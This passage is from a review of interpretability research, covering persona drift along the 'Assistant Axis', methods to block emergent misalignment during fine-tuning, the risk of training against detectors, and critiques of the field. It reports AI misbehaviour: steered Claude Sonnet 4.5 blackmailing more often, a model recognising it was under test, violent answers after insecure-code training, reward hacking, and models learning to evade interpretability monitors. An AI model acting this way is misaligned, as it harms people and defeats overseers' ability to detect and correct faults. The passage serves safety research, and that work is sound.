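Such a signal helps only if it appears before the ability does. Barez and colleagues note that a mechanism can develop gradually before the ability appears suddenly, but that internal changes and changes in behaviour need not happen together. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for internal signs of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to generalise. It tracks changes in the paths that examples take through a large model after the loss has levelled off.

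These studies forecast models' skills but not their values. Olsson and colleagues mention that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, can also appear abruptly. To forecast this, researchers would first need something to measure inside the model.

### Jack Lindsey's practice and the Assistant project

Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic starts with an interesting question or a strange behaviour. The researchers try features, probes, steering and prefilling until they work out what is going on, and usually use objective tests only at the end. Lindsey finds these tests useful as a final check but is wary of focusing on them earlier.

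The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when the team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed people more often. DeepMind's team points out that blackmail would have been a terrible target to optimise, because the researchers needed an unbiased measure of how often the model misbehaved. Stopping the model from mentioning tests would have been too loose a target, since several steering vectors did that without increasing blackmail.

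The project on the Assistant, the helpful character that chat models learn to play, also began without a clear goal. The result was a paper by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), *The Assistant Axis*. They asked three open models to play 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a bard and a ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each. They averaged the activations for each character and looked for the direction along which the averages varied most. It was much the same in all three models, with consultants and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The default Assistant was near the consultants' extreme. The team then defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between two averages:

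$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{characters}}$$

Next, they had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. In one of these, Qwen 3 32B told a user with worried relatives, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." In a separate experiment, the further a model was from the Assistant in one reply, the more likely it was to comply with a harmful request in the next (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

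To prevent drift, the team set a minimum $\tau$ for how Assistant-like the activations could be:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

Suppose $v$ has length 1, $\tau$ is 5, and the activation's position along the axis is 3. The formula adds $2v$, which raises the position to 5. It leaves positions above 5 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, applying the formula cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that lure models into harmful roles, without reducing performance on four tests of ability. But the team had compared many settings on these same tests, so new tests might show a smaller benefit.

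Lu and colleagues didn't study any frontier or reasoning models. *ContextEcho* (2026) has since tested 23 frontier models in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some, although coding had kept Lu and colleagues' models stable in short conversations. The drift was in what the models wrote, and the Assistant Axis may not be the cause. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that the axis was only partly shared across languages. Steering a model away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced more harmful help than steering along the English one, so a limit calibrated on English may work less well in other languages.

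Lu and colleagues propose tracking how training data move a model along such directions. Forecasters studying changes in a model's character could measure this movement, but the team hasn't yet tested whether it predicts any of those changes.

### When critics accept exploration

DeepMind's team accepts early access to frontier models as a reason for Lindsey to explore so freely. That access clearly mattered for the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it explains less about the Assistant project, which used models that anyone can download.

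Good judgement, the other reason the team accepts, is harder to assess in advance. DeepMind advises researchers to look at their track record. It suggests that those who have explored several times without confirming anything interesting consider more directed work, where they can build skills that make later exploration more productive.

Lindsey and DeepMind both want a final test. In a project that DeepMind's team supervised, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study why models make things up. They came across features that seemed active only when the model knew facts about the person or thing it was asked about. Steering with these features made the model invent answers when it should have admitted ignorance, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. The steering test was convincing partly because the researchers hadn't searched for features that affect whether a model declines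 to answer.

A test like this suits a discovery about a current model better than a theory that may take years to develop. One commenter on the DeepMind post would allow research without a test if the researchers can explain why one is hard to find and why the work is worth doing anyway. The reply called this reasonable but a high bar. DeepMind's team suggests that people who expect future AI to differ fundamentally from language models study topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition.

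## The case for using interpretability during training

When Nanda's discussion group scored arguments for interpretability in 2022, Nanda was most interested in their disagreement about when to use the tools. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* favours auditing finished models. Nanda argues that a model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so a deceptive model might be easy to detect from its internals even if its outputs never reveal the deception. Nanda compares this to having one's mind read by sophisticated aliens, since a person wouldn't know how to think deceptive thoughts that the aliens' tools would miss. Using the tools in training would put pressure on the model to pass their checks, and Nanda expected this to break the tools.

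Others in the group took the opposite view, arguing that only a skilled deceiver might fool the tool. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors, would have to pass through unskilled deceivers to reach a skilled one. Using the tool to penalise the first clumsy attempts might therefore prevent training from producing deceptive models at all. This argument assumes that deception develops gradually. If it appeared as abruptly as induction heads do, there might be no clumsy stage to penalise.

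In the group's ranking of the 19 arguments, noticing misalignment during training and intervening came sixth, and building an interpretability tool into the training objective came 13th. Neither side had much evidence at the time, but researchers have since tried several ways of using a model's internals to change what it learns.

### Two lessons in the same data

Many of the experiments concern emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and it then expressed a willingness to harm people in answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3.1 completes the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, the model wrote "end the friendship", but after training on insecure code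 it described making the person beg for their life at gunpoint.

A model fine-tuned on insecure code can learn to write flawed code or, more broadly, to be malicious. Both lessons fit the training examples, so a researcher might be able to favour one without changing them. Google DeepMind proposes, as a proxy task, changing what a model learns during fine-tuning while keeping the data and training objective the same.

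Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the broad lesson harder to learn. Researchers first find directions in the model's activations, for example with an SAE, and decide which ones represent unwanted concepts. They then fine-tune the model while deleting those directions:

$$h \leftarrow h - VV^{\top}h$$

The columns of $V$ are the unwanted directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If an activation extends 3 units along one of them, the formula subtracts those 3 units and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After training, the researchers stop deleting the directions and test the model as usual.

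According to Schreiber and Goldstein, CAFT cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models with 24 and 32 billion parameters. They add that CAFT takes a lot of work because someone has to train an SAE and interpret its features for every new model.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise unwanted features instead of deleting them. They compared a model before and after it became misaligned and picked 20 SAE features that passed two tests. Steering with the feature had to make the original model misbehave, and steering the other way had to improve the misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty:

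$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_k \text{ReLU}\left(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\right)^2$$

Here $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. The penalty is zero unless training pushes the feature above its original level. (The full formula also covers features that weaken as a model becomes misaligned.)

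Ustaomeroglu and Qu found the 20 features using bad financial advice, but penalising them also worked in other domains, such as bad legal advice and insecure code. Across six domains, the penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and models learned the narrow task about 4% less well. These results come from a single pass through the training data. When they kept training, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty.

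### Supplying the trait so the model need not learn it

Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper on persona vectors introduced preventative steering, which adds an unwanted trait during fine-tuning but not afterwards. Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that represent character traits such as malice, sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) or a tendency to make things up. To find the vector for malice, researchers prompt a model to answer questions maliciously, then prompt it to do the opposite, and subtract the average activations for the second set of answers from those for the first. During fine-tuning, they replace the activation $h$ at a chosen layer with $h + \epsilon v$, where $v$ is the persona vector and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the steering.

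Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured how steering with a malice vector affects training. Malicious training examples normally push the activations further along the vector, but when the vector has already been added, training pushes them back. The researchers confirmed that the direction of this push affects how much malice a model learns. But steering still gave some protection when they removed the push along the vector, so that push can't be the whole explanation.

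Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on malicious answers and had another model score its malice from 0 to 100. Steering cut the score from 91.7 to 33.3 on the most extreme data and from 34.3 to 1.3 on milder data. Steering with a random vector of the same length barely helped.

To see what else steering might block, the researchers rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still pick up. About 99% of the model's text was in capitals without steering, but only about 51% with it. Stronger steering prevented nearly all the malice but also blocked the capitals. A developer who uses the method therefore has to decide how much ordinary learning to give up.

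A more everyday use is teaching a model new facts. Training on true facts the model has never seen is much like training on invented ones, so it may also teach the model to make things up. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased in 20 ways. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%. Preventative steering strong enough to keep hallucination at its original level left accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model as it answered left accuracy at only 37% for the same reduction in hallucination. This is good evidence for intervening during training instead of correcting the model afterwards, though it comes from one small model.

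Chen and Arditi also checked that the model kept its general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that this check isn't enough. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on data that made it hallucinate, and steered against hallucination. The model's hallucination score fell only to 77%, but prompts meant to extract harmful help succeeded 4% of the time instead of 72%. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of such prompts from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small rise could be chance. Tang and colleagues also steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may partly explain why steering reduced the traits so little.

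### Probes as a source of reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of the model's attempts. Scoring an attempt at a maths problem is easy when the answer is known, but scoring a long factual essay takes a lot of work because it means checking every claim. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Goodfire, uses probes to do most of the checking.

The researchers started with Google's Gemma 3 12B and questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or hallucinated. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to find claims and another to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe flags a claim, the claim goes back to Gemma in a separate context, and Gemma maintains, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes score the retractions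 and corrections. The reward is their score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. During training, these probes run on the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text, so the reward doesn't depend on the activations of the model being trained.

The full system hallucinated 58% less than the original model when it could pick the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 of those points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which reduced errors in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The original model hallucinated roughly 31% less when given the probes and inserted corrections without reinforcement learning. Much of the benefit therefore comes from checking and correcting answers while the model is in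 use, so the result is weaker evidence for changing what a model learns than the 58% figure suggests.

Still, the trained model made about 63 claims per answer, as many as before training, so it didn't avoid errors by saying less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had checked everything.

### Goodfire's intentional design

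Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* presents the hallucination work as an early example of a larger plan. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again, hoping their tests catch whatever went wrong. Goodfire wants developers to see what each training example would teach the model and choose which of those things it learns.

Its example is a text that solves a maths problem in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire used an SAE to break this change to the model into labelled parts. Some concerned pirate speech, and others incidental habits such as beginning sentences with "So". A developer could then write "stop talking like a pirate", and software would find the relevant parts and block them. Eventually, a language model with a written set of principles might do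 this for every training example.

Goodfire's main rule is "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the error). Goodfire expects that simple attempts to stop a model from learning something will fail if the data require the model to learn it. It therefore looks for ways to guide the model towards another solution that also fits the data, and lists CAFT and preventative steering among its inspirations.

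Goodfire has a commercial interest in the idea. The company announced intentional design along with a $150 million funding round that valued it at $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. In Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interviewer asked whether OpenAI could have avoided releasing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o if it had worked with Goodfire. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, replied, "I think so." The interpretability experiments above don't support such a confident answer, because none of them used a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

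### Training against a detector

When Goodfire published its plan, a forum question titled *goodfire and training on interpretability* asked whether the company was using "The Most Forbidden Technique". The worry is that training against a detector would leave the fault in the model but stop the detector from finding it. Many safety researchers therefore want to keep interpretability out of training and use it as an independent test of the finished model.

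Nanda, who favoured auditing in 2022, now defends research on both uses. Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Developers already train on behaviour and then test behaviour. Whether training on internals is worse is an empirical question, and Nanda doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test anyway.

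One commenter replied that the important thing is to keep some detector that training hasn't touched. The commenter also expects companies to assume that a useful technique is harmless until someone proves otherwise. This is a good reason to study the damage before anyone sells the technique, and Nanda's position is compatible with that. Nanda isn't sure that using these methods on frontier models would be good overall, and thinks the engineering is too inconvenient for companies to adopt them soon. Another commenter thought the engineering would take only a few days.

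Advocates think some designs are much safer than others. Nanda is most hopeful about methods like CAFT that nudge a model towards one of several solutions, because getting around them only has to be harder than learning the preferred solution. The experiments on emergent misalignment support this for short training runs, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer runs show that the protection can wear off.

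Goodfire's other safeguard is to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model. It reports that this remained effective over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning and that the probes still worked on the trained model. Prasad and colleagues caution that more training might change this. Hallucination is also a relatively easy case, because developers can use a web search to check whether the probes are still accurate. They have no such independent check for a hidden goal, where they would most need the detector to keep working.

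Goodfire also suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to use little compute, while a test before release can use slower and more thorough ones. This would help only if the second set still worked after training had made the first unreliable, and Goodfire acknowledges that tools that share assumptions about how models represent concepts could fail together. The proposal is still hypothetical.

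### When better data is simpler

Even if these methods are safe, developers may not need them. Google DeepMind calls "just get better data" an extremely strong baseline. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, put it to the test. They mixed ordinary helpful answers into the harmful fine-tuning data, choosing those with the highest score

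$$s = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

where each $L$ is a model's average prediction error on the answer, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that stops very low errors from distorting the score. If the aligned model's error is 1.0 and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is about 0.5. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model would find surprising, so learning it should pull the model away from misalignment. They also left out refusals, which had made the model less coherent.

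Adding 5% more data in this way cut emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B by an average of 94.3% across four datasets, compared with 96.6% for preventative steering. Steering gave more coherent answers, but on three of the datasets it stopped the model from fully learning the narrow task.

The difference was larger in reinforcement learning. Training on maths problems raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With strong preventative steering, accuracy fell to 38%, but mixing in randomly chosen safety data did not hurt accuracy. This was a small experiment on one task, but reinforcement learning is where Goodfire thinks developers most need help.

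Stopping training earlier can be simpler still. Schreiber and Goldstein found that only 2 of 12 open models consistently became misaligned after training on insecure code, and that the misalignment appeared late in training. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, they could avoid it by stopping early and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

Advocates of using a model's internals during training reply that a developer has to suspect a fault before choosing data to fix it. Kaczér and colleagues needed deliberately misaligned models to select their data. The selection also worked on insecure code, though, even when those models had been trained only on bad medical, legal and security advice. Goodfire adds that in reinforcement learning nobody can read all the data in advance, because the model produces it as it trains.

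### Questions to answer first

Most of the results above come from brief fine-tuning, so the most urgent question for this position is which interventions still work with longer training and larger models. Developers need to know whether an intervention removes a fault or only delays it.

Nanda also wants to know whether new probes and other kinds of interpretability tools still work on a model that was trained against a frozen probe. Nanda is more worried about repeatedly retraining the probe as the model trains, which might make the model hard to probe at all. Researchers can study this on small models now, before companies have a reason to use the methods on large ones.

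Goodfire's plan depends on better ways to predict what a model will learn from a training example. Goodfire calls its own pirate analysis "somewhat hacky". The meaning of a feature may also change during training, so a label that was right at the start may be wrong by the end. Goodfire sees an advantage in working on this during training, because interpretability researchers can measure whether their tools make a model learn what they intended.

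The case also depends on finding a fault that better data can't easily fix. Google DeepMind suggests working on models that behave well in training but not in the real world. More examples of good behaviour might not help such a model, since it already behaves well on the examples it sees.

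## The case against prioritising interpretability

Better training data is only one alternative to interpretability. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, went through Nanda's longlist and concluded that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Nanda mostly sided with opponents of this long critique.

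Sceptics often conflate three claims: that interpretability cannot work, that it will not work in time, and that other work is a better use of researchers' time. A result can refute one without refuting the others. If researchers fully reverse-engineered a frontier model in 2040, they would show that interpretability can work, but perhaps too late to matter. Segerie's essay makes all three claims but relies mostly on the last.

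### Prediction and deception

Nanda hoped that interpretability would help people predict future systems, and gave induction heads as an example. Segerie answered that researchers had discovered the jump in ability by measuring the loss and testing whether the model could copy random tokens. Interpretability only showed that those heads formed at the same time. Researchers also observed grokking before anyone explained it. DALL-E 2 couldn't spell words in its images. Google's Imagen could two months later, but nobody had used interpretability to predict whether the next model would be able to.

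Later work has answered part of Segerie's criticism. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts when induction heads will form, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* used one circuit to forecast another. But both concern a simple ability that appears early in training, so the criticism still stands for the abilities people worry about.

Segerie argued that auditors have easier ways to look for deception than interpretability. They can question a model under many prompts, study model organisms, or read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Segerie thought it about 60% likely that models near human level would have to reason in readable language, which would be much easier to monitor than activations. Auditors would learn little from going through a model's features one by one, because a feature isn't dangerous by itself. A feature for guns might belong to a model that plans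 violence or to one that recognises weapons in photographs.

Models now write long reasoning, and people investigating single incidents have relied on it more than on activations. But auditors sometimes need more than a model's words and actions. They did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested, and again in the worst of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, although the tool for reading activations gave only weak evidence in that incident.

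Ngo replied that Segerie was judging new science in the wrong way, since nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Ngo saw interpretability as the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this was reason enough to pursue it. But the same reply would justify almost any basic research. It's a good answer to someone who demands a detailed plan, but it doesn't help anyone decide how many people should work on interpretability instead of other research.

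### How little the explanations explain

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made a more quantitative objection to bottom-up work in the written dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). Bottom-up work starts from small components such as neurons and circuits and builds towards an account of the whole model. Greenblatt thought the explanations it had produced captured too little of what models do.

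Researchers can measure this by swapping an explanation's predictions into the model, as in Gao's test of feature explanations, and calculating a score:

$$f = \frac{L_{\text{crude}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{crude}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact model and $L_{\text{explained}}$ is the loss with the explanation's predictions in place. $L_{\text{crude}}$ is the loss with a crude substitute, such as the component's average value. If $f$ is 1, the explanation works as well as the real component.

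The textbook account of induction heads does poorly on this measure. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that a simple version of the account explained only 35% of the loss in a small model. A more general version explained 89%, partly because it included routes by which information reached the heads that the simple version left out.

An explanation of a model may score highly and still miss what matters. Suppose a crude predictor has a loss of 5.0 and a strong model has a loss of 2.0. An explanation with a loss of 2.06 accounts for 98% of the difference, but a model from the previous generation might do equally well. By Greenblatt's rough calculation, an explanation of GPT-4 that missed 2% of its performance would be about as good as GPT-3.5. The missing 2% might include everything that made GPT-4 more dangerous than GPT-3.5, so Greenblatt set the bar for large models at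 about 99%.

Commenting on Segerie's essay, Greenblatt suggested scoring explanations by training compute instead. An explanation would score 10% if it performed as well as the same model would after 10% of its training compute. Each further reduction in loss takes much more compute than the last, so Greenblatt guessed that work on curve detectors (neurons in image models that respond to curved edges), which explained about half the loss, would score well under 10%. Bushnaq later made a similar complaint about SAEs in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. Raising a language model's loss from 1.5 to 2.0 does far more damage than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0, but nearly all SAE papers use a scale on which the two look the same.

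Nanda doubted that anyone needed 99%. Much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 probably came from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 got the answer right, and researchers could study those places. The measurement itself might also cause some of the missing performance, since replacing one component puts the rest of the model in a state it never encountered in training. But Nanda found the comparison between the two models compelling, and admitted he would be much less optimistic if researchers really did need 99%.

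Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, the other sceptic in the dialogue, proposed a test. Nanda's students would choose a task that a large model does far better than a small one, and look for an explanation that recovers 80% of the difference in performance. The sceptics expected them to fail, and Nanda wasn't very hopeful either.

Scores since then have not supported bottom-up work, and Gao reports zeros on the strictest tests. But Nanda's point has also held up. Researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 using one direction in its activations and could ignore nearly everything else in the model.

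Greenblatt called the field a reasonable bet for some resources and didn't want it to stop. Greenblatt wanted each line of research to have either a measurable use, with results that improve over time, or a clear argument for why it will be useful later. Greenblatt worried about research with neither, but was happy for some people to ignore the question of usefulness. Greenblatt would also support methods that lose to simpler ones at first, as long as someone eventually compares them.

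DeepMind's proxy tasks are a way to meet the first condition, and Gao tries to meet the second with an argument about debuggers and unfamiliar future models. Lindsey's exploratory projects often meet neither at the start, but they can meet the first with a test at the end.

### Studying models from the top down

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that bottom-up research rests on a mistaken picture of neural networks.

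Some critics argue that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact and the whole has properties that no single component has. Scientists seldom explain such systems component by component. Meteorologists don't track every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain them, engineers could presumably replace the model with something much smaller. Researchers can shorten an explanation by leaving out rare cases, but dangerous behaviour often occurs in those cases.

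Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has achieved little in more than a decade of work. In 2021, researchers found what looked like a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of texts. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task. When the team changed the task's format slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance.

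They would rather start with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering that Hendrycks helped to develop. They say they have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. They point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that researchers can learn little from studying a single component.

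The essay counts saliency maps among the failures of mechanistic interpretability. These maps highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image model's decision, and Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to exclude such methods. The failures with BERT and Chinchilla are more relevant, and they resemble Drori's later finding that small circuits can be misleading.

The argument about rare cases also counts against top-down work, because a coarser description usually leaves out more exceptions than a detailed one. Olah's example of a gas that condenses into a liquid shows why people may need the finer theory when the coarse one fails. A useful explanation also doesn't have to fit in a paragraph, just as a mechanic can repair a car with a thick manual by looking up only the relevant page.

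*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* assumes the opposite, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. Neither assumption has to hold for every part of every network. Gao and colleagues found short, mechanistic circuits for closing quotation marks and brackets, but their models were small and built to be readable.

Hendrycks and Hiscott were largely right about where useful results would come from. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis are both patterns across many neurons, and researchers found them without tracing circuits. DeepMind's broad definition of mechanistic interpretability includes explaining behaviour with such patterns, so this evidence supports moving researchers within the field more than moving them out of it.

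### Speeding up AI development

Segerie also warned that interpretability could do harm. Engineers can use knowledge of how models work to build stronger ones, and they may find this easier than making models safer because safety is harder to measure.

In at least one documented case, interpretability research informed the design of a new kind of language model. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes H3, a design from December 2022 that can handle longer texts than a transformer. The compute that a transformer's attention needs grows with the square of the text's length, while H3's grows only slightly faster than the length itself. H3's designers wanted it to match attention at recalling what had followed an earlier token, such as predicting "blue" after "red blue red". Their sketch of how a two-layer attention model does this drew on Olsson and colleagues' work on induction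 heads. The people who built Hyena, a successor to H3, also credited mechanistic research as an inspiration. Some see this influence as a danger, but Potts counts H3 among the benefits of interpretability.

One commenter on the case replied that no advance of this kind had contributed to the best models or remained useful as models grew. That claim now looks weak, because Mamba, which builds on H3, has since been used in large models such as AI21's Jamba. It's hard to say how much of Mamba's success is due to the research on induction heads, since engineers had other reasons to look for alternatives to attention that need less compute.

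In the same discussion, another participant argued that a discovery useful for both alignment and capabilities will mostly help capabilities, because that work is easier and more people do it. Someone else pointed out that this doesn't follow. One more way to improve a model may add little when many already exist, while a single workable alignment method could be very valuable when there are hardly any.

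*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) collected several researchers' opinions on the risk that such research would advance AI capabilities. Ngo thought this was far down the list of things to worry about. Nanda thought interpretability had done little for capabilities or alignment so far, mostly because researchers weren't very good at it yet. Bushnaq expected alignment to require enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, and saw a high risk that such understanding would also bring massive capability gains. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, wanted people to share findings only within a community committed to not using them to advance capabilities.

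Segerie has since withdrawn most of the charge that interpretability speeds up AI progress. The charge was hard to reconcile with the complaint that interpretability explains very little, because research that explains little can't speed up progress much. Both can be true if the danger arrives when the field starts to succeed, as Bushnaq feared.

### False reassurance

The other possible harm is that people will think they understand a model when they don't. Saliency maps are a good example, though they aren't typical of mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a study in which the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so the maps can't have shown what the network had learned, even though they looked convincing.

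Sam Marks and two colleagues tried a similar check on SAEs, which Marks described in a comment on the 2023 dialogue. They randomised the weights of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and trained SAEs on its activations. Most of the features had no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a particular token, such as "man". Features from the trained model looked much better. This suggests that SAEs pick up something that models learn, although other researchers have since reported plausible-looking explanations from SAEs trained on random networks.

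False reassurance about interpretability has also appeared in policy debates. One policy memo dismissed worries about the "black box" nature of AI models by claiming that recent advances had "resolved this issue". Anthropic's interpretability researchers have said clearly that they haven't solved it, but others can still exaggerate their results.

Other methods can also give developers false reassurance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misleading 0% came from behavioural tests, and Anthropic's overconfident first account of the cybersecurity incidents came from written reasoning. In both cases, giving up interpretability would have left people with at least as much false reassurance.

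### Impossible, too late or a poor use of people

The claim that interpretability cannot work is the hardest to defend. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, notes that a blanket critique has to show that, in the vast majority of plausible futures, interpretability would not noticeably improve safety. *The limited upside of interpretability* comes close to making such a critique. It suggests that an AI agent and its environment may be "computationally irreducible", meaning that the most efficient way to predict what the agent will do is to run it and watch. But it also gives coarse models a realistic chance of making reliable predictions of limited scope. Gao and colleagues predicted an error in ordinary models from a circuit in a sparse one, so some behaviour can be predicted without running the model. It is still unclear whether anyone could explain a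 whole frontier model.

It's easier to argue that interpretability won't work in time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was optimistic about an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing partly in response, recommended planning on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability won't work out. Google DeepMind's team has in effect accepted that assumption about near-complete reverse engineering, but not about partial understanding, which people already use. Segerie's own plan to slow AI development and wait a couple of decades before trying to align powerful systems weakens the objection somewhat, because it would give interpretability researchers that time too.

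Even if interpretability works in time, an additional researcher might do more good elsewhere. Segerie reported that in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training course in AI safety, were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. Segerie wanted more people to work on tests for dangerous capabilities, technical standards for regulation, and explaining the risks to the public. Segerie argued that enough coordination between developers could prevent a catastrophe, but that no amount of interpretability could do so alone.

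Ngo rejected most of the essay but agreed that, based on these figures, people were probably giving interpretability too much weight. But the figures describe students and newcomers, who may choose a project because it teaches them useful engineering. They are weaker evidence about where experienced researchers should work.

Shah thought the objection was too broad, because any technique for building aligned models can also help capabilities, and optimising a model against any such technique may teach the model to evade it. If those are reasons to avoid interpretability, they are also reasons to avoid most technical alignment work. Segerie accepted that this was close to the underlying concern, and thought governance was the more neglected field. People who disagree about governance can therefore agree about what interpretability has achieved and still disagree about whether to prioritise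 it.

Shah argued that interpretability could give safety researchers new abilities, such as checking what topics a model was internally considering as it answered a question, or working out after an alarming incident whether the model had been deceptive or had not known a relevant fact. Shah also favoured practical tasks, because researchers who have misunderstood a model will fail at them. Both the question about incidents and the emphasis on tasks became central to DeepMind's programme in 2025.

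By then the pragmatic camp had accepted much of the sceptics' case. Its researchers try prompting first, compare their tools with simpler methods, and don't expect to prove a model safe by listing its features. Orgad and colleagues begin their paper with the "mounting concern" that much interpretability research has had no practical impact, a complaint that in 2023 came mainly from critics. Greenblatt's demand for a measurable use is now so influential that Yogesh blames that kind of test for driving out research aimed at understanding.

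The camp has not accepted Segerie's advice about careers. DeepMind's team moved to other problems, mostly ones where experience with models' internals still helps, and it wants others in the field to do the same. Segerie made an exception for people with a strong comparative advantage in interpretability, and most of that team would probably qualify.

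## Can a large network be understood almost completely?

Gao's plan to reverse-engineer whole networks makes sense only if researchers can explain one almost completely. DeepMind's team doubts that they can, largely because of its experience with SAEs. In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire reopened the question by arguing that single neurons, which most of the field had given up on, are interpretable.

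### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Superposition gave researchers a reason to stop studying single neurons, since a label explains little if a neuron's features ended up together almost by accident. They built SAEs to untangle the features, but an SAE never rebuilds an activation vector exactly:

$$h = \hat h + e$$

Here $\hat h$ is what the SAE's features account for and $e$ is what they miss. To find out how much $e$ matters, researchers feed $\hat h$ to the rest of the model in place of $h$. Gao and other OpenAI researchers did this to GPT-4 in 2024, using an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. On the compute-based scale that Greenblatt suggested, this is a score of 10%. They replaced the activations at only one layer, and describing the features in words would have lost more.

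Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that these errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size do, so $e$ probably contains information that the model uses.

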